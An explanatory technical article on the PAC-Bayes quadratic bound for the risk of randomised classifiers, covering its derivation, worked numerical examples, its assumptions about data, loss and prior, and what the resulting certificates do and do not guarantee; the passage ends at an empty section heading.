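# The PAC-Bayes quadratic bound on the risk of randomised classifiers: statement, assumptions and tightness in practice

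## What a PAC-Bayes bound says about a randomised classifier

A PAC-Bayes bound is an upper limit, from statistical learning theory, on how often a randomised classifier will err on new examples. A classifier is a function that assigns labels to inputs, such as a neural network that reads handwritten digits. A randomised classifier draws its parameters afresh from a probability distribution each time it makes a prediction. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct" and describes guarantees that hold with high probability whatever the source of the data. "Bayes" refers to the prior distribution, which the method borrows from Bayesian statistics but uses differently. *PAC-Bayes with Backprop* (Rivasplata, Tankasali and Szepesvári, 2019) introduced the PAC-Bayes quadratic bound, which depends on four quantities: the classifier's error rate on the training examples, the divergence of its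 parameter distribution from a prior fixed in advance, the number of training examples, and a chosen confidence level.

### Why training error is not enough

A classifier's error rate on its training examples usually underestimates its error rate on new ones, because training picks the classifier for doing well on exactly those examples. Suppose 1,000 classifiers each guess yes-or-no labels at random, so each has a true error rate of 50 percent. On a set of 100 examples, the luckiest of them will more often than not make 34 errors or fewer. Someone who selects that classifier sees an error rate of about 34 percent, although its true rate is still 50 percent.

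A classifier's risk is much easier to bound using examples that played no part in choosing the classifier. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, gives the example of a weather forecaster that always predicts "no rain" and is wrong on 38 days out of 100. If nobody looked at those days before fixing the rule, each day is like a flip of a biased coin, where the bias is the rule's true error rate. The binomial distribution then gives a 90 percent confidence interval of 0.30 to 0.47 for that rate. A confidence limit computed this way is called a held-out test bound, and the examples it uses cannot also be used for training. A PAC-Bayes bound allows the same examples to be used for both, but includes an extra penalty to correct for the selection.

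Neither kind of bound requires knowledge of the data distribution, which nobody can write down for data such as handwritten digits. Langford names one assumption that nobody can verify: the examples are drawn independently from the same distribution that will supply the new examples. Even if this holds, a sample can be very unrepresentative by chance. The bound therefore has a confidence parameter δ, the maximum probability, over the draw of the sample, that the bound fails. At δ = 0.05, it fails for at most one sample in twenty.

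### Loss, risk and the randomised classifier

A loss function scores a single prediction. The zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, and the bounds here allow any loss between 0 and 1. The risk of a classifier is its expected loss on a new example, which under zero-one loss is its true error rate. The empirical risk is its average loss over the n available examples. The forecaster above has an empirical risk of 0.38, but we cannot observe its risk.

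Ordinary training gives a neural network one setting of its numerical weights. A randomised classifier instead has a probability distribution Q over settings. For each new input, it draws a setting from Q and uses it to predict. Its risk, L(Q), is the average risk of the individual settings, weighted by Q, and its empirical risk, p̂, is the same average of their empirical risks. If Q gives probability 0.75 to a classifier with a 10 percent error rate and 0.25 to one with a 30 percent error rate, then L(Q) = 0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.15.

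Q can also be used without drawing new weights for every prediction. In *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020) also tested a network that always predicts with the mean of Q, and an ensemble that takes a vote among many draws from Q. These are different classifiers from the randomised one, so L(Q) is not their error rate. In *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, McAllester (2003) expected averaging over classifiers to do even better than picking one at random, but left proving a correspondingly better guarantee as an open problem.

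### Measuring the distance from the prior

PAC-Bayes bounds compare Q with a second distribution, the prior Q0, which must not depend on the examples used to compute the bound. A typical prior for a neural network is a Gaussian centred on each weight's random starting value. Q is called the posterior and may depend on the data in any way.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the posterior Q has moved from the prior Q0. It is the average of the natural logarithm of Q(w)/Q0(w) over weights w drawn from Q, where Q(w) and Q0(w) are the probabilities (or densities) of w under the two distributions. It is zero when the distributions coincide and positive otherwise. Maurer (2004), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, interprets it as the information gained in going from prior to posterior, information that normally comes from the sample.

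For two one-dimensional Gaussians, a posterior with mean μ1 and variance σ1² and a prior with mean μ0 and variance σ0², the divergence has a closed form:

KL(Q||Q0) = ½ [ log(σ0²/σ1²) + (μ1 − μ0)²/σ0² + σ1²/σ0² − 1 ]

A Gaussian posterior with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 has a divergence of 0.5 from a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and the same standard deviation. Narrowing the posterior to a standard deviation of 0.5 raises the divergence to 0.82, and narrowing it to 0.01 raises it to 4.6. The divergence grows without limit as the posterior shrinks towards a single point. For a network whose weights vary independently, the total divergence is the sum of the divergences of the individual weights.

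A second divergence applies to error rates. The binary kl, in small letters, is the KL divergence between two coins, one that lands heads with probability p̂ and one that lands heads with probability p:

kl(p̂||p) = p̂ log(p̂/p) + (1 − p̂) log((1 − p̂)/(1 − p))

The kl divergence is 0.0121 for coins with probabilities 0.02 and 0.05, but only 0.0018 for coins with probabilities 0.47 and 0.50, although both pairs are three points apart. By the Chernoff bound, the probability that a coin with bias p shows a share of heads of p̂ or less in n flips, where p̂ < p, is at most e^(−n·kl(p̂||p)). In 1,000 flips, a coin with bias 0.05 therefore shows 2 percent heads or fewer with probability at most about 5 in a million. For a fair coin and 47 percent heads, the limit is 17 percent. A low observed error rate thus determines the true rate more precisely than one near 50 percent does, and the quadratic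 bound makes use of this.

### Why randomising helps

Older bounds correct for selection by measuring the size of the whole collection of classifiers that training could have chosen from. The usual measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the collection can label in every possible way. For neural networks, it is typically at least the number of weights, as Dziugaite and Roy (2017) note in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*. Such a bound is useless for a network with more weights than training examples, and modern networks often have far more.

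If the classifiers form a list, a prior can give each one a probability. McAllester shows that a bound for a single chosen classifier then needs a penalty based on the logarithm of one over its prior probability. For a prior probability of 1/1,000, the logarithm is 6.9. This fails when weights vary continuously, as in a neural network, because a prior such as a Gaussian gives any exact setting a probability of zero, which makes the penalty infinite.

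A randomised classifier avoids the difficulty because its posterior can cover a region of settings, and a region can have positive prior probability. Spreading the posterior also helps when there are finitely many classifiers. Under a uniform prior on 1,000 classifiers, the KL divergence is log 1,000, or 6.9, for a posterior concentrated on one classifier, and log 10, or 2.3, for a posterior spread evenly over the best 100. If those 100 have similar training errors, the randomised classifier loses little accuracy and reduces the divergence by two thirds.

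The number of weights affects the penalty only through this divergence. If a network has a million weights and training shifts the mean of each by a hundredth of its prior standard deviation, with the spread unchanged, each weight adds 0.00005 to the divergence, for a total of 50. A single weight whose mean moved by ten prior standard deviations would also add 50.

A wide posterior keeps the divergence low but may raise p̂, because noise in the weights can spoil predictions. A good bound therefore requires a network that still classifies well when its weights change a little.

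### Vacuous and tight bounds

An upper bound of 1 on the error rate is correct but vacuous. No error rate exceeds 1, so the bound holds for every classifier, whatever the data. On a two-class problem with equally common labels, even a bound of 0.5 is weak, because tossing a coin has an expected error rate of 0.5.

A bound is tight when its value is close to the true risk. Researchers cannot observe the true risk, so they compare the computed value, called a risk certificate, with the error rate on a separate test set. For a network with 2 percent test error, a certificate of 3 percent is tight, while one of 40 percent is loose but not vacuous. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues accept this standard and write that certificates "will not impress" until they match or closely follow test error. Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, add a more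 demanding comparison with the test bound that one could have computed by holding out some of the data.

### From McAllester to the quadratic bound

Guedj (2019) traces PAC-Bayes to remarks that Shawe-Taylor and Williamson made in 1997. McAllester's *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (1999) set out to combine an informative prior with guarantees valid for every data distribution, as an alternative to the VC dimension. His *PAC-Bayesian Model Averaging* (1999) gave the square-root bound, in which the penalty is roughly the square root of the KL divergence over twice the sample size. John Langford and Matthias Seeger tightened this in 2001 by stating the guarantee in terms of the binary kl, and the quadratic bound derives from their inequality. In 2004 Maurer reduced a term in that inequality from log(2n) to log(2√n). At n = 10,000, this lowers the failure probability for a given bound value from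 1 in 100 to below 1 in 10,000.

In 2001, Langford and Rich Caruana applied the inequality to a neural network with Gaussian noise on its weights. Interest grew much later, after Dziugaite and Roy minimised a PAC-Bayes bound to train networks with millions of weights on far fewer examples, and obtained non-vacuous values. Their training objective was essentially the square-root bound, which is loose at the low error rates that people train networks to reach. Rivasplata and colleagues derived the quadratic bound from the Langford–Seeger inequality by a step that is tighter at those rates. The bound is named after a quadratic inequality that they solve in the derivation. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues extended the experiments to convolutional networks and to priors learned from part of the data. They trained on an objective built from the quadratic bound but computed the certificates by solving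 the Langford–Seeger inequality numerically, which gives lower values than the quadratic formula.

### A posterior without Bayes' rule

In Bayesian statistics, the posterior is the rescaled product of the prior and the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data under each setting of the parameters. The prior and likelihood therefore determine the posterior uniquely. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) describes this posterior as the Bayesian representation of uncertainty about a model's parameters. In PAC-Bayes, the prior is only a reference point, and the posterior need not be derived from it through a likelihood. The same guarantee applies whether the posterior comes from gradient descent or is written down by hand after looking at the data.

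Suppose the prior gives equal weight to two classifiers, A with 5 errors on 100 examples and B with 10. A Bayesian who assumes that noise flips one label in ten must favour A by 9⁵ to 1, or about 59,000 to 1. A user of PAC-Bayes may instead weight A and B 70 to 30, and the bound holds for that choice too.

Bayesian probabilities are only as trustworthy as the prior and likelihood behind them, but the PAC-Bayes guarantee, as McAllester stresses, does not depend on the truth of the prior. A poor prior makes the KL divergence large and the bound loose but still valid. Germain and colleagues showed in 2016 that the optimal PAC-Bayes posterior is the Bayesian one when the loss is the negative logarithm of the likelihood. In general, though, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues see no sense in asking whether a PAC-Bayes posterior approximates the "true" one, because no true one exists.

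### The quadratic bound in words

The prior and the value of δ are fixed before the n training examples are drawn. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw, the true error rate of the randomised classifier is at most its training error plus a penalty. This holds for every posterior at once, so one can choose the posterior after seeing the data. The penalty depends on the training error and on a complexity term K, which is the KL divergence plus a logarithmic term in δ and n, all divided by n. If the classifier makes no training errors, the penalty is 2K. Otherwise it is larger, and when K is small compared with the training error, it is roughly the square root of twice the product of K and the training error.

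## The quadratic bound and its derivation

### The theorem

Suppose that the n examples come independently from one distribution, which can be any distribution at all, and that the loss lies between 0 and 1. Fix a prior Q0 and a confidence parameter δ between 0 and 1 before seeing the examples. Rivasplata and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the examples, the following holds simultaneously for all posteriors Q:

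L(Q) ≤ ( √(p̂ + K/2) + √(K/2) )²

K = ( KL(Q||Q0) + log(2√n/δ) ) / n

Here p̂ is the empirical risk of Q on the same n examples, and log is the natural logarithm. Multiplying out the square gives a second form, which separates the training error from the penalty:

L(Q) ≤ p̂ + K + √(2p̂K + K²)

The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, the bound holds for all Q simultaneously. If "for all Q" came first, the theorem would only guarantee that the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ for each Q separately, and the samples on which it fails could differ from one Q to another. That would be enough for someone who fixed Q before seeing the data. But training uses the sample to choose Q, and may choose a posterior for which the bound fails on that sample. The theorem as proved confines all failures to a single event of probability at most δ. Outside that event,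 the bound holds for every posterior, including whichever one gradient descent reaches.

If Q gives weight to settings that the prior rules out, the KL divergence is infinite and the bound is true but empty.

The proof first uses probability theory to establish the PAC-Bayes-kl inequality, kl(p̂||L(Q)) ≤ K, then uses only algebra to turn it into an explicit bound on L(Q). The steps below largely follow Seldin's textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), which proves each of them. E_S denotes an average over samples, and E_Q and E_Q0 denote averages over weight settings w drawn from Q and Q0.

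### One classifier

Take a single setting w, chosen without looking at the data, with risk L(w) and empirical risk p̂(w). Maurer showed that

E_S[ exp( n·kl(p̂(w)||L(w)) ) ] ≤ 2√n

The exponent measures how far this classifier's empirical risk is from its true risk. For a large sample, the exponent averages about one half, but on rare samples it is large and its exponential is enormous. The inequality limits how much those rare samples can add to the average of the exponential.

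Under zero-one loss, the number of errors k follows a binomial distribution. Writing C(n,k) for the number of ways to choose k examples out of n, and L for L(w), the probability of k errors is C(n,k) L^k (1 − L)^(n−k). On a sample with k errors, the exponential equals (k/(nL))^k · ((n−k)/(n(1−L)))^(n−k). When we multiply the two, every power of L and 1 − L cancels, which leaves

C(n,k) · (k/n)^k · (1 − k/n)^(n−k)

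The expectation is the sum of these terms for k from 0 to n. The sum does not depend on L(w), so we can bound the expectation even though L(w) is unknown. We measure the gap with the binary kl because it makes L(w) cancel. For n = 2 the three terms are 1, ½ and 1, so the expectation is 2.5, which is less than 2√2 ≈ 2.83.

Each term is the probability that a coin with bias k/n lands heads exactly k times in n flips, so no term exceeds 1 and the sum of the n + 1 terms is at most n + 1. Maurer's limit is lower because most terms are far below 1. Stirling's approximation for factorials gives about √(n/(2πk(n−k))) for a term, or 0.08 for 50 heads in 100 flips. The terms add up to at most e^(1/(12n))·√(πn/2) + 2, which is below 2√n once n reaches 8. Seldin notes that a direct calculation confirms the limit for n from 1 to 7.

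A sharper bound on the sum would gain little. Germain, Lacasse, Laviolette and colleagues (2015) state in *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* that the sum lies between √n and 2√n, so only the constant can improve. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, use a bound of the same family with 2 + √(2n) in place of 2√n, which is smaller for n ≥ 12. At n = 30,000 and δ = 0.025, this reduces the logarithmic term by 0.34, from about 9.5.

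Maurer proved that the worst case for losses between 0 and 1 is when every loss is either 0 or 1. The exponential is a convex function of the n losses, so its expectation cannot fall when we replace each loss with a random 0 or 1 of the same mean. The limit of 2√n therefore holds for any loss in this range. Seldin points out that the limit can be loose when the loss varies little. If a classifier's loss were ½ on every example, its empirical risk would always equal its risk, but the inequality would still allow a gap between them.

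### From one classifier to every posterior

The next step averages the exponential over the prior. Define

Z = E_Q0[ exp( n·kl(p̂(w)||L(w)) ) ]

Z is a single number for each sample. We cannot compute it because it contains the unknown risks, but we can bound its mean, which is an average over samples of an average over the prior. If we swap the two averages, the inner one is taken over samples for a fixed classifier, and the single-classifier result bounds it by 2√n. The mean of Z is therefore also at most 2√n. The swap is valid only because the prior does not depend on the sample.

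Markov's inequality says that a non-negative random quantity exceeds its mean divided by δ with probability at most δ. Hence, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Z ≤ 2√n/δ

For n = 30,000 and δ = 0.025, the mean of Z is at most 346 and the threshold is 13,856. Only this step uses any of the failure probability, and it concerns only Z, which does not depend on Q. Maurer considers it the loosest step of the proof.

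To bring in the posterior, the proof uses the change of measure inequality. For any function f of the weights and any posterior Q,

E_Q[ f(w) ] ≤ KL(Q||Q0) + log E_Q0[ exp(f(w)) ]

To prove it, we write f(w) as the sum of log(Q(w)/Q0(w)) and log(exp(f(w))·Q0(w)/Q(w)), and average both terms over Q. The average of the first term is the KL divergence. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the second is at most the logarithm of the average of exp(f(w))·Q0(w)/Q(w) over Q. The weighting by Q cancels the Q(w) in the denominator, which leaves the average of exp(f(w)) over the prior.

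For example, if the prior is uniform on 1,000 classifiers and Q picks one of them with certainty, the KL divergence is log 1,000. The inequality then reduces to the fact that exp(f) for the chosen classifier is no larger than the sum of exp(f) over all 1,000.

Now set f(w) = n·kl(p̂(w)||L(w)). The average over the prior becomes Z, so on every sample where Z is below its threshold,

E_Q[ n·kl(p̂(w)||L(w)) ] ≤ KL(Q||Q0) + log(2√n/δ)

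The change-of-measure inequality is deterministic and holds for every Q, so a single bound on Z covers all posteriors at once. The older way to cover many classifiers is the union bound, which adds up their separate failure probabilities. Seldin describes change of measure as a replacement for the union bound when there are uncountably many classifiers, as there are when weights vary continuously.

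The left-hand side is still an average of divergences, one for each w, and the theorem is about the divergence between two averages, p̂ and L(Q). The binary kl is convex in its two arguments taken together, so Jensen's inequality applies again:

kl(p̂||L(Q)) ≤ E_Q[ kl(p̂(w)||L(w)) ]

Dividing by n gives the PAC-Bayes-kl inequality, kl(p̂||L(Q)) ≤ K.

It is unclear whether the log(2√n) term in K is necessary. For a single classifier fixed in advance, a direct argument gives kl(p̂(w)||L(w)) ≤ log(1/δ)/n without it. Foong and colleagues noted in 2021 that whether a PAC-Bayes bound can also omit the term had been an open question since Langford posed it in 2002. Maurer mentions proofs that shrink or remove the dependence on n, but they multiply the KL divergence by a constant greater than one, which gives a worse bound when the divergence is large. At n = 30,000 the log(2√n) term is only 5.8.

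### The quadratic inequality

The PAC-Bayes-kl inequality limits L(Q) but leaves it inside two logarithms, and no formula solves for it. We can find the limit numerically, which is kl inversion, or replace the binary kl with something smaller and simpler. Rivasplata and colleagues took the second route, with a refined form of Pinsker's inequality:

kl(p̂||p) ≥ (p − p̂)²/(2p)  for p̂ < p

We can check this inequality by comparing slopes. Hold p̂ fixed and let p increase from p̂. Both sides start at zero. The left side rises with slope (p − p̂)/(p(1 − p)), which is at least (p − p̂)/p. The right side has slope (p − p̂)/p − (p − p̂)²/(2p²), which is at most (p − p̂)/p, so the left side never falls below the right. García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025) use nearly the same argument in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates for neural networks*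 to prove a slightly stronger inequality, with 2p(1 − p̂) in the denominator. This replaces K with (1 − p̂)K in the final bound, which changes little when the training error is low.

Replacing the binary kl with the refined Pinsker lower bound, (p − p̂)²/(2p), loosens the risk bound. For p̂ = 0.02 and p = 0.05, the binary kl is 0.0121, the refined lower bound is 0.0090, and the ordinary Pinsker lower bound, 2(p − p̂)², is only 0.0018. The refined version is tighter at low error rates because it divides by 2p.

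If L(Q) is no larger than p̂, the quadratic bound is true already, because its right-hand side is never below p̂. Otherwise the two inequalities combine to give (L(Q) − p̂)² ≤ 2K·L(Q), and taking square roots gives

L(Q) − p̂ ≤ √(2K·L(Q))

The unknown risk is on both sides. Writing x for √L(Q) turns this into the quadratic inequality that the bound is named after:

x² − √(2K)·x − p̂ ≤ 0

The expression on the left is at most zero only between its two roots, so x cannot exceed the larger root:

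x ≤ ( √(2K) + √(2K + 4p̂) ) / 2 = √(K/2) + √(p̂ + K/2)

Squaring both sides gives the theorem.

The algebra adds no chance of failure, so the quadratic bound and kl inversion hold on the same samples with the same δ, and one can compute both for the same posterior without any correction. Inversion never gives a larger value than the quadratic bound, because the quadratic formula relaxes the inequality that inversion solves exactly.

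### Reading the formula

If the randomised classifier makes no training errors, p̂ is zero and the quadratic bound reduces to 2K. Since kl(0||p) = −log(1 − p), the PAC-Bayes-kl inequality gives L(Q) ≤ 1 − e^(−K), which is close to K when K is small. The quadratic bound is then about twice as large as the bound from the kl inequality. The factor of two comes from the refined Pinsker inequality, which at p̂ = 0 replaces −log(1 − p), roughly p when p is small, with p/2.

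When K is small beside p̂, the square root dominates the penalty, which is then about √(2p̂K). This equals √(2nK) times √(p̂/n), and the second factor is roughly the standard error of an error rate p̂ measured on n examples. A one-sided 97.5 percent limit for a classifier tested on fresh data lies about two standard errors above the observed rate. The quadratic bound lies at least √(2nK) standard errors above it, where nK is the KL divergence plus the logarithmic term. With nK = 40, that is about nine standard errors. The margin is this large because the bound must allow for any choice of posterior after seeing the data.

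The two cases also differ in how quickly more data reduces the penalty. With the KL divergence held fixed, K falls almost in proportion to 1/n, so ten times the data makes a penalty of 2K nearly ten times smaller. A penalty of √(2p̂K) falls like 1/√n, and the same increase makes it only about three times smaller. Seldin calls the 1/n behaviour a "fast convergence rate" and traces it to the binary kl itself. The change from one case to the other is gradual, and the two terms under the square root, 2p̂K and K², are equal when K is twice the training error.

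At the other extreme, the bound becomes vacuous. Setting x = 1 in the quadratic shows that its value reaches 1 when

K = (1 − p̂)²/2

The quadratic formula reaches 1 at K = 0.5 for a classifier with no training errors and at K = 0.125 for one with 50 percent training error. It exceeds 1 for larger K. The kl-inverted value stays below 1 for every finite K, as long as p̂ is below 1. With p̂ = 0.02, it is about 0.44 when the quadratic formula reaches 1.

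For n = 30,000, δ = 0.025 and p̂ = 0.02, the limit on K corresponds to a KL divergence of about 14,400. A network with a million weights would reach this value if training moved the mean of each weight by 0.17 prior standard deviations and left the spread unchanged.

### A worked example

Take n = 30,000 examples, δ = 0.025, a KL divergence of 30 and a training error of 2 percent. The logarithmic term is log(2 × 173.2/0.025) = log 13,856 = 9.54. Then

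K = (30 + 9.54)/30,000 = 0.00132

The first form of the bound gives (√0.02066 + √0.00066)² = (0.1437 + 0.0257)² = 0.0287. The second gives the same value, 0.02 + 0.0013 + 0.0074 = 0.0287. With probability at least 97.5 percent over the draw of the examples, every posterior with this training error and divergence has a true error rate of at most 2.87 percent. The classifier makes 600 errors on the 30,000 training examples, and the bound allows an average of up to 861 on a fresh set of the same size.

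The table changes the inputs and keeps δ at 0.025.

| Training error | KL divergence | n | K | Bound | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 30 | 30,000 | 0.00132 | 0.0287 | 0.0087 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 30,000 | 0.00032 | 0.0239 | 0.0039 |
| 0.02 | 300 | 30,000 | 0.0103 | 0.0531 | 0.0331 |
| 0.02 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 0.100 | 0.239 | 0.219 |
| 0.02 | 30 | 3,000 | 0.0128 | 0.0588 | 0.0388 |
| 0.02 | 30 | 300,000 | 0.00014 | 0.0225 | 0.0025 |
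| 0.02 | 300 | 300,000 | 0.00104 | 0.0276 | 0.0076 |
| 0 | 30 | 30,000 | 0.00132 | 0.0026 | 0.0026 |
| 0.04 | 30 | 30,000 | 0.00132 | 0.0517 | 0.0117 |

Multiplying the KL divergence by ten loosens the bound almost as much as dividing the sample size by ten, because K depends mainly on the ratio of the two. The sample size has slightly more influence because it also divides the logarithmic term. That term keeps the penalty from falling below 0.0039, nearly half its original value, even when the posterior is identical to the prior and the divergence is zero.

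More data lowers the bound less than in the row for n = 300,000 and a divergence of 30, because the divergence rarely stays constant as n grows. The posterior depends on the sample, and Maurer considers it usual in machine learning for the divergence to grow faster than the logarithm of n. If it grew in proportion to n, from 30 to 300, ten times the data would lower the bound only from 0.0287 to 0.0276.

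Training error affects the bound both directly and through the penalty. Raising it from 2 to 4 percent adds 2.3 percentage points to the bound, 0.3 of which come from the larger penalty.

Differentiating the formula shows how many extra training errors are worth accepting to reduce the divergence. One unit of KL divergence raises the bound by the same amount as B/(B − p̂) training errors, where B is the value of the bound. Here the ratio is 0.0287/0.0087, or about 3.3. A change to the posterior that lowers the divergence by ten therefore improves the bound if it adds 20 errors, but worsens it if it adds 50. The ratio falls towards one as the penalty grows to make up nearly all of the bound.

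In practice, the KL divergence is usually the input that loosens the bound most. García-Pérez and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with priors that used no training data. The three training objectives they compared first gave divergences of 0.033 to 0.065 per example, compared with 0.001 in the calculation above. The logarithmic term is only 0.0003 per example. With a training error of 2 percent and 30,000 examples, a divergence of 0.033 per example would raise the bound from 0.0287 to about 0.10.

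## Assumptions and the confidence parameter

The quadratic bound holds for any data distribution and any posterior under three conditions. The examples must be independent draws from one distribution, the loss must lie between 0 and 1, and the prior must not depend on the examples used to compute the bound. If a condition fails, one can still compute the formula but cannot detect the failure from the result.

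### Independent examples from one distribution

The proof uses independence to bound the average of exp(n·kl(p̂(w)||L(w))) by 2√n for a single classifier. This step relies on the number of errors following a binomial distribution, which requires the examples to be drawn independently.

Suppose a dataset consists of one example copied 100 times. A classifier with a true error rate of 50 percent is equally likely to get every copy right or every copy wrong. The average of the exponential is then 2^100, or about 10^30, but the proof works only if it is at most 20. When the classifier gets every copy right, the formula gives a bound of 0.12 for a KL divergence of zero and δ = 0.05. This is below the true error rate, so the bound fails on half of all samples instead of at most one in twenty.

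Real datasets more often contain near-duplicates, such as consecutive frames of a video or several scans of one patient. In the earlier worked example, 30,000 examples gave a bound of 2.87 percent. If they are 3,000 examples recorded ten times each, the correct n is 3,000 and the bound is 5.88 percent.

The distribution must also stay the same when the classifier goes into use. Suppose a classifier misses 20 percent of diseased patients and raises a false alarm for 1 percent of healthy ones. If 5 percent of patients have the disease, its risk is 1.95 percent. In a specialist clinic where half the patients have the disease, its risk is 10.5 percent. A certificate of 3 percent computed on the first group is correct for that group, but the risk in the clinic is more than three times as high as the certificate allows.

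Lamb and colleagues explain what this condition means for language models that judge whether another model's responses are safe. The distribution depends on the model that writes the responses, its sampling settings, its system prompt and the mix of user prompts. A change to any of these requires a new certificate, computed on labelled examples from the new distribution. One of their datasets consists of attempts to persuade a model to ignore its safety training. The bound covers such hostile content as long as future attempts come from the same distribution, so it does not cover attackers who adapt to the judge after certification.

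### A loss between 0 and 1

Maurer reduces general losses to the zero-one case by writing any list of n losses as a weighted average of lists that contain only zeros and ones. This is impossible if a loss can exceed 1, and the binary kl is also undefined for numbers above 1.

If the loss has no upper limit, rare but very large losses can dominate the risk and still be absent from the sample. Suppose the loss is zero except on one input in a million, where it is ten million. The risk is 10, but a sample of 30,000 examples contains no such input with probability 97 percent, so the empirical risk is usually zero. If the loss could not exceed 1, inputs this rare would add at most a millionth to the risk.

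Neural networks usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. This loss grows without bound as that probability approaches zero. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues raise any probability below 0.00001 to that value, which caps the loss at log 100,000, or 11.5, and then divide the loss by 11.5. A bound of 0.02 on the rescaled loss corresponds to a bound of 0.23 on the capped cross-entropy. It does not limit the average of the original loss, which could be infinite.

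The zero-one loss and the Brier loss need no adjustment. The Brier loss, which Lamb and colleagues also certify, is the squared difference between a predicted probability and a label of 0 or 1.

### A prior independent of the sample

The prior must not depend on the sample, because the proof swaps the order of the averages over samples and over the prior. A prior that depends on the sample can put more weight on classifiers whose empirical risk on that sample is lower than their true risk.

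The quadratic formula can give a false bound if the prior is chosen after training. Suppose training on 30,000 handwritten digits produces a lookup table that stores every training image with its label and returns "0" for any other image. The table makes no training errors but misclassifies about 90 percent of new images. If the prior is then chosen to match the posterior, with all its weight on this table, the KL divergence is zero, and at δ = 0.025 the formula gives a bound of 0.06 percent.

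A prior chosen in advance could not have favoured the table over other labellings. If it had spread its weight evenly over all the ways to assign one of ten digits to each of 30,000 images, the divergence would have been 30,000 × log 10, or about 69,000. K would then be 2.3 and the bound vacuous.

Centring a Gaussian prior on weights already trained on the same examples is a milder version of the same error. The divergence then measures only how far the posterior moves from those weights, and leaves out how much the weights themselves depend on the sample.

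The function that maps weights to predictions must also be independent of the sample. Some analyses replace a trained network with a linear approximation around its final weights. This approximation depends on the sample, so even a standard Gaussian prior on its weights does too.

#### Random initial weights

The prior can be centred on random initial weights, even though the usual theorems take the prior as fixed. Rivasplata and colleagues argue that the bound only requires a prior that does not depend on the data, and that the randomness of the initial weights comes from outside the training process. One could draw the random seed before collecting any examples. For each value of the seed, the prior is then a fixed distribution, and the theorem applies to it.

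The argument fails if the data influence the seed. Someone who tries 1,000 seeds and keeps the one with the lowest bound has used the sample to choose the prior, and must adjust the bound to account for that choice. Scaling the initialisation to statistics of the training images would also make the prior depend on the sample.

Rivasplata and colleagues also had a practical reason for this centre. In earlier experiments, resetting many of a trained network's weights to their initial values had little effect on its predictions. This suggests that a good posterior may not require every weight to move far from its initial value.

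#### Splitting the data

One can learn a prior from data by dividing the examples into two parts before training, then using the first to fit the prior and the second to compute the bound. Because the examples are independent, the second part is independent of the first. Given the first part, the prior is fixed, so the theorem applies to the second part as it would if the prior had been chosen without data.

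The theorem places no restriction on the posterior, so it can be trained on both parts. But p̂ must be the error on the second part alone, and n must be the number of examples in that part. If 60,000 examples are split evenly, the bound uses n = 30,000. Halving n nearly doubles K for a given divergence, so the split lowers K only if the learned prior reduces the divergence by more than about half. In practice, the reduction is often much larger.

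Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues describe an alternative to splitting the data. Dziugaite and Roy (2018) trained the prior on the whole dataset with a noisy form of gradient descent and added a correction to the bound. The correction relied on differential privacy, which limits how much any single example can affect a procedure's output. The noisy training has this property in the limit of infinitely many steps, but there was no guarantee for a finite number of steps.

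Lamb and colleagues point out that the prior must be independent of the sample but may depend on the distribution the sample was drawn from. It can therefore be chosen using other examples from that distribution. A pretrained model, for instance, can serve as the centre of the prior, as long as its training data did not include the certification examples.

### What the theorem does not assume

The theorem makes no assumption about the training algorithm, and Maurer states it for any map from samples to posteriors. Training may stop early, get stuck in a poor solution or contain a programming error, and the bound for the resulting posterior is still valid. Bad training shows up as a high p̂ or a large divergence. The theorem applies only to the correct values of these two quantities, so it does not cover errors in the code that computes them.

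The bound holds even if the prior is wrong or predicts poorly. In the MNIST experiments of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, the fully connected network at the centre of the data-free prior misclassified 88 percent of test digits, about as many as random guessing would.

The theorem also allows noisy labels. If annotators mislabel 3 percent of examples at random, the bound applies to how often the classifier disagrees with the annotators' labels, including the wrong ones, and not to how often it disagrees with the correct labels.

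### What the bound certifies

The bound covers only the randomised classifier, but most people who deploy a classifier want a fixed one. *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization* (Leblanc and Germain, 2025) gives the example of breast cancer diagnosis, where a patient must receive one consistent answer and randomly varying predictions would erode trust.

A network that always uses the mean of the posterior can behave very differently from the randomised one. For example, a classifier with a single weight w might multiply its input by w² and predict the sign of the result, where the correct label is the sign of the input. If the posterior is split evenly between w = −1 and w = 1, the randomised classifier is always correct. The posterior mean is w = 0, so the mean classifier always outputs zero and can do no better than guess.

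In practice, the network with mean weights usually does better than the randomised classifier. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained a fully connected network on MNIST with the quadratic objective and a data-free prior. The test error was 9.2 percent for the randomised classifier, 5.6 percent for the network with mean weights, and 5.7 percent for a vote among 100 draws.

The risk of a majority vote can also be lower or higher than L(Q). For example, Q might give equal weight to 101 classifiers. If 40 of them err on each input, L(Q) is about 40 percent, but the vote never errs. If 51 of them err on the same tenth of the inputs and there are no other errors, L(Q) is about 5 percent, but the vote errs 10 percent of the time.

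The error rate of the vote is at most 2L(Q). The vote is wrong on an example only when classifiers with at least half of the weight in Q are wrong on it, so the randomised classifier has at least a one-half chance of error on that example. A bound of 2.87 percent on the randomised classifier therefore guarantees an error rate of at most 5.74 percent for the full vote. This guarantee is usually pessimistic because it does not account for the errors of different classifiers cancelling out.

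### Guarantees for a single classifier

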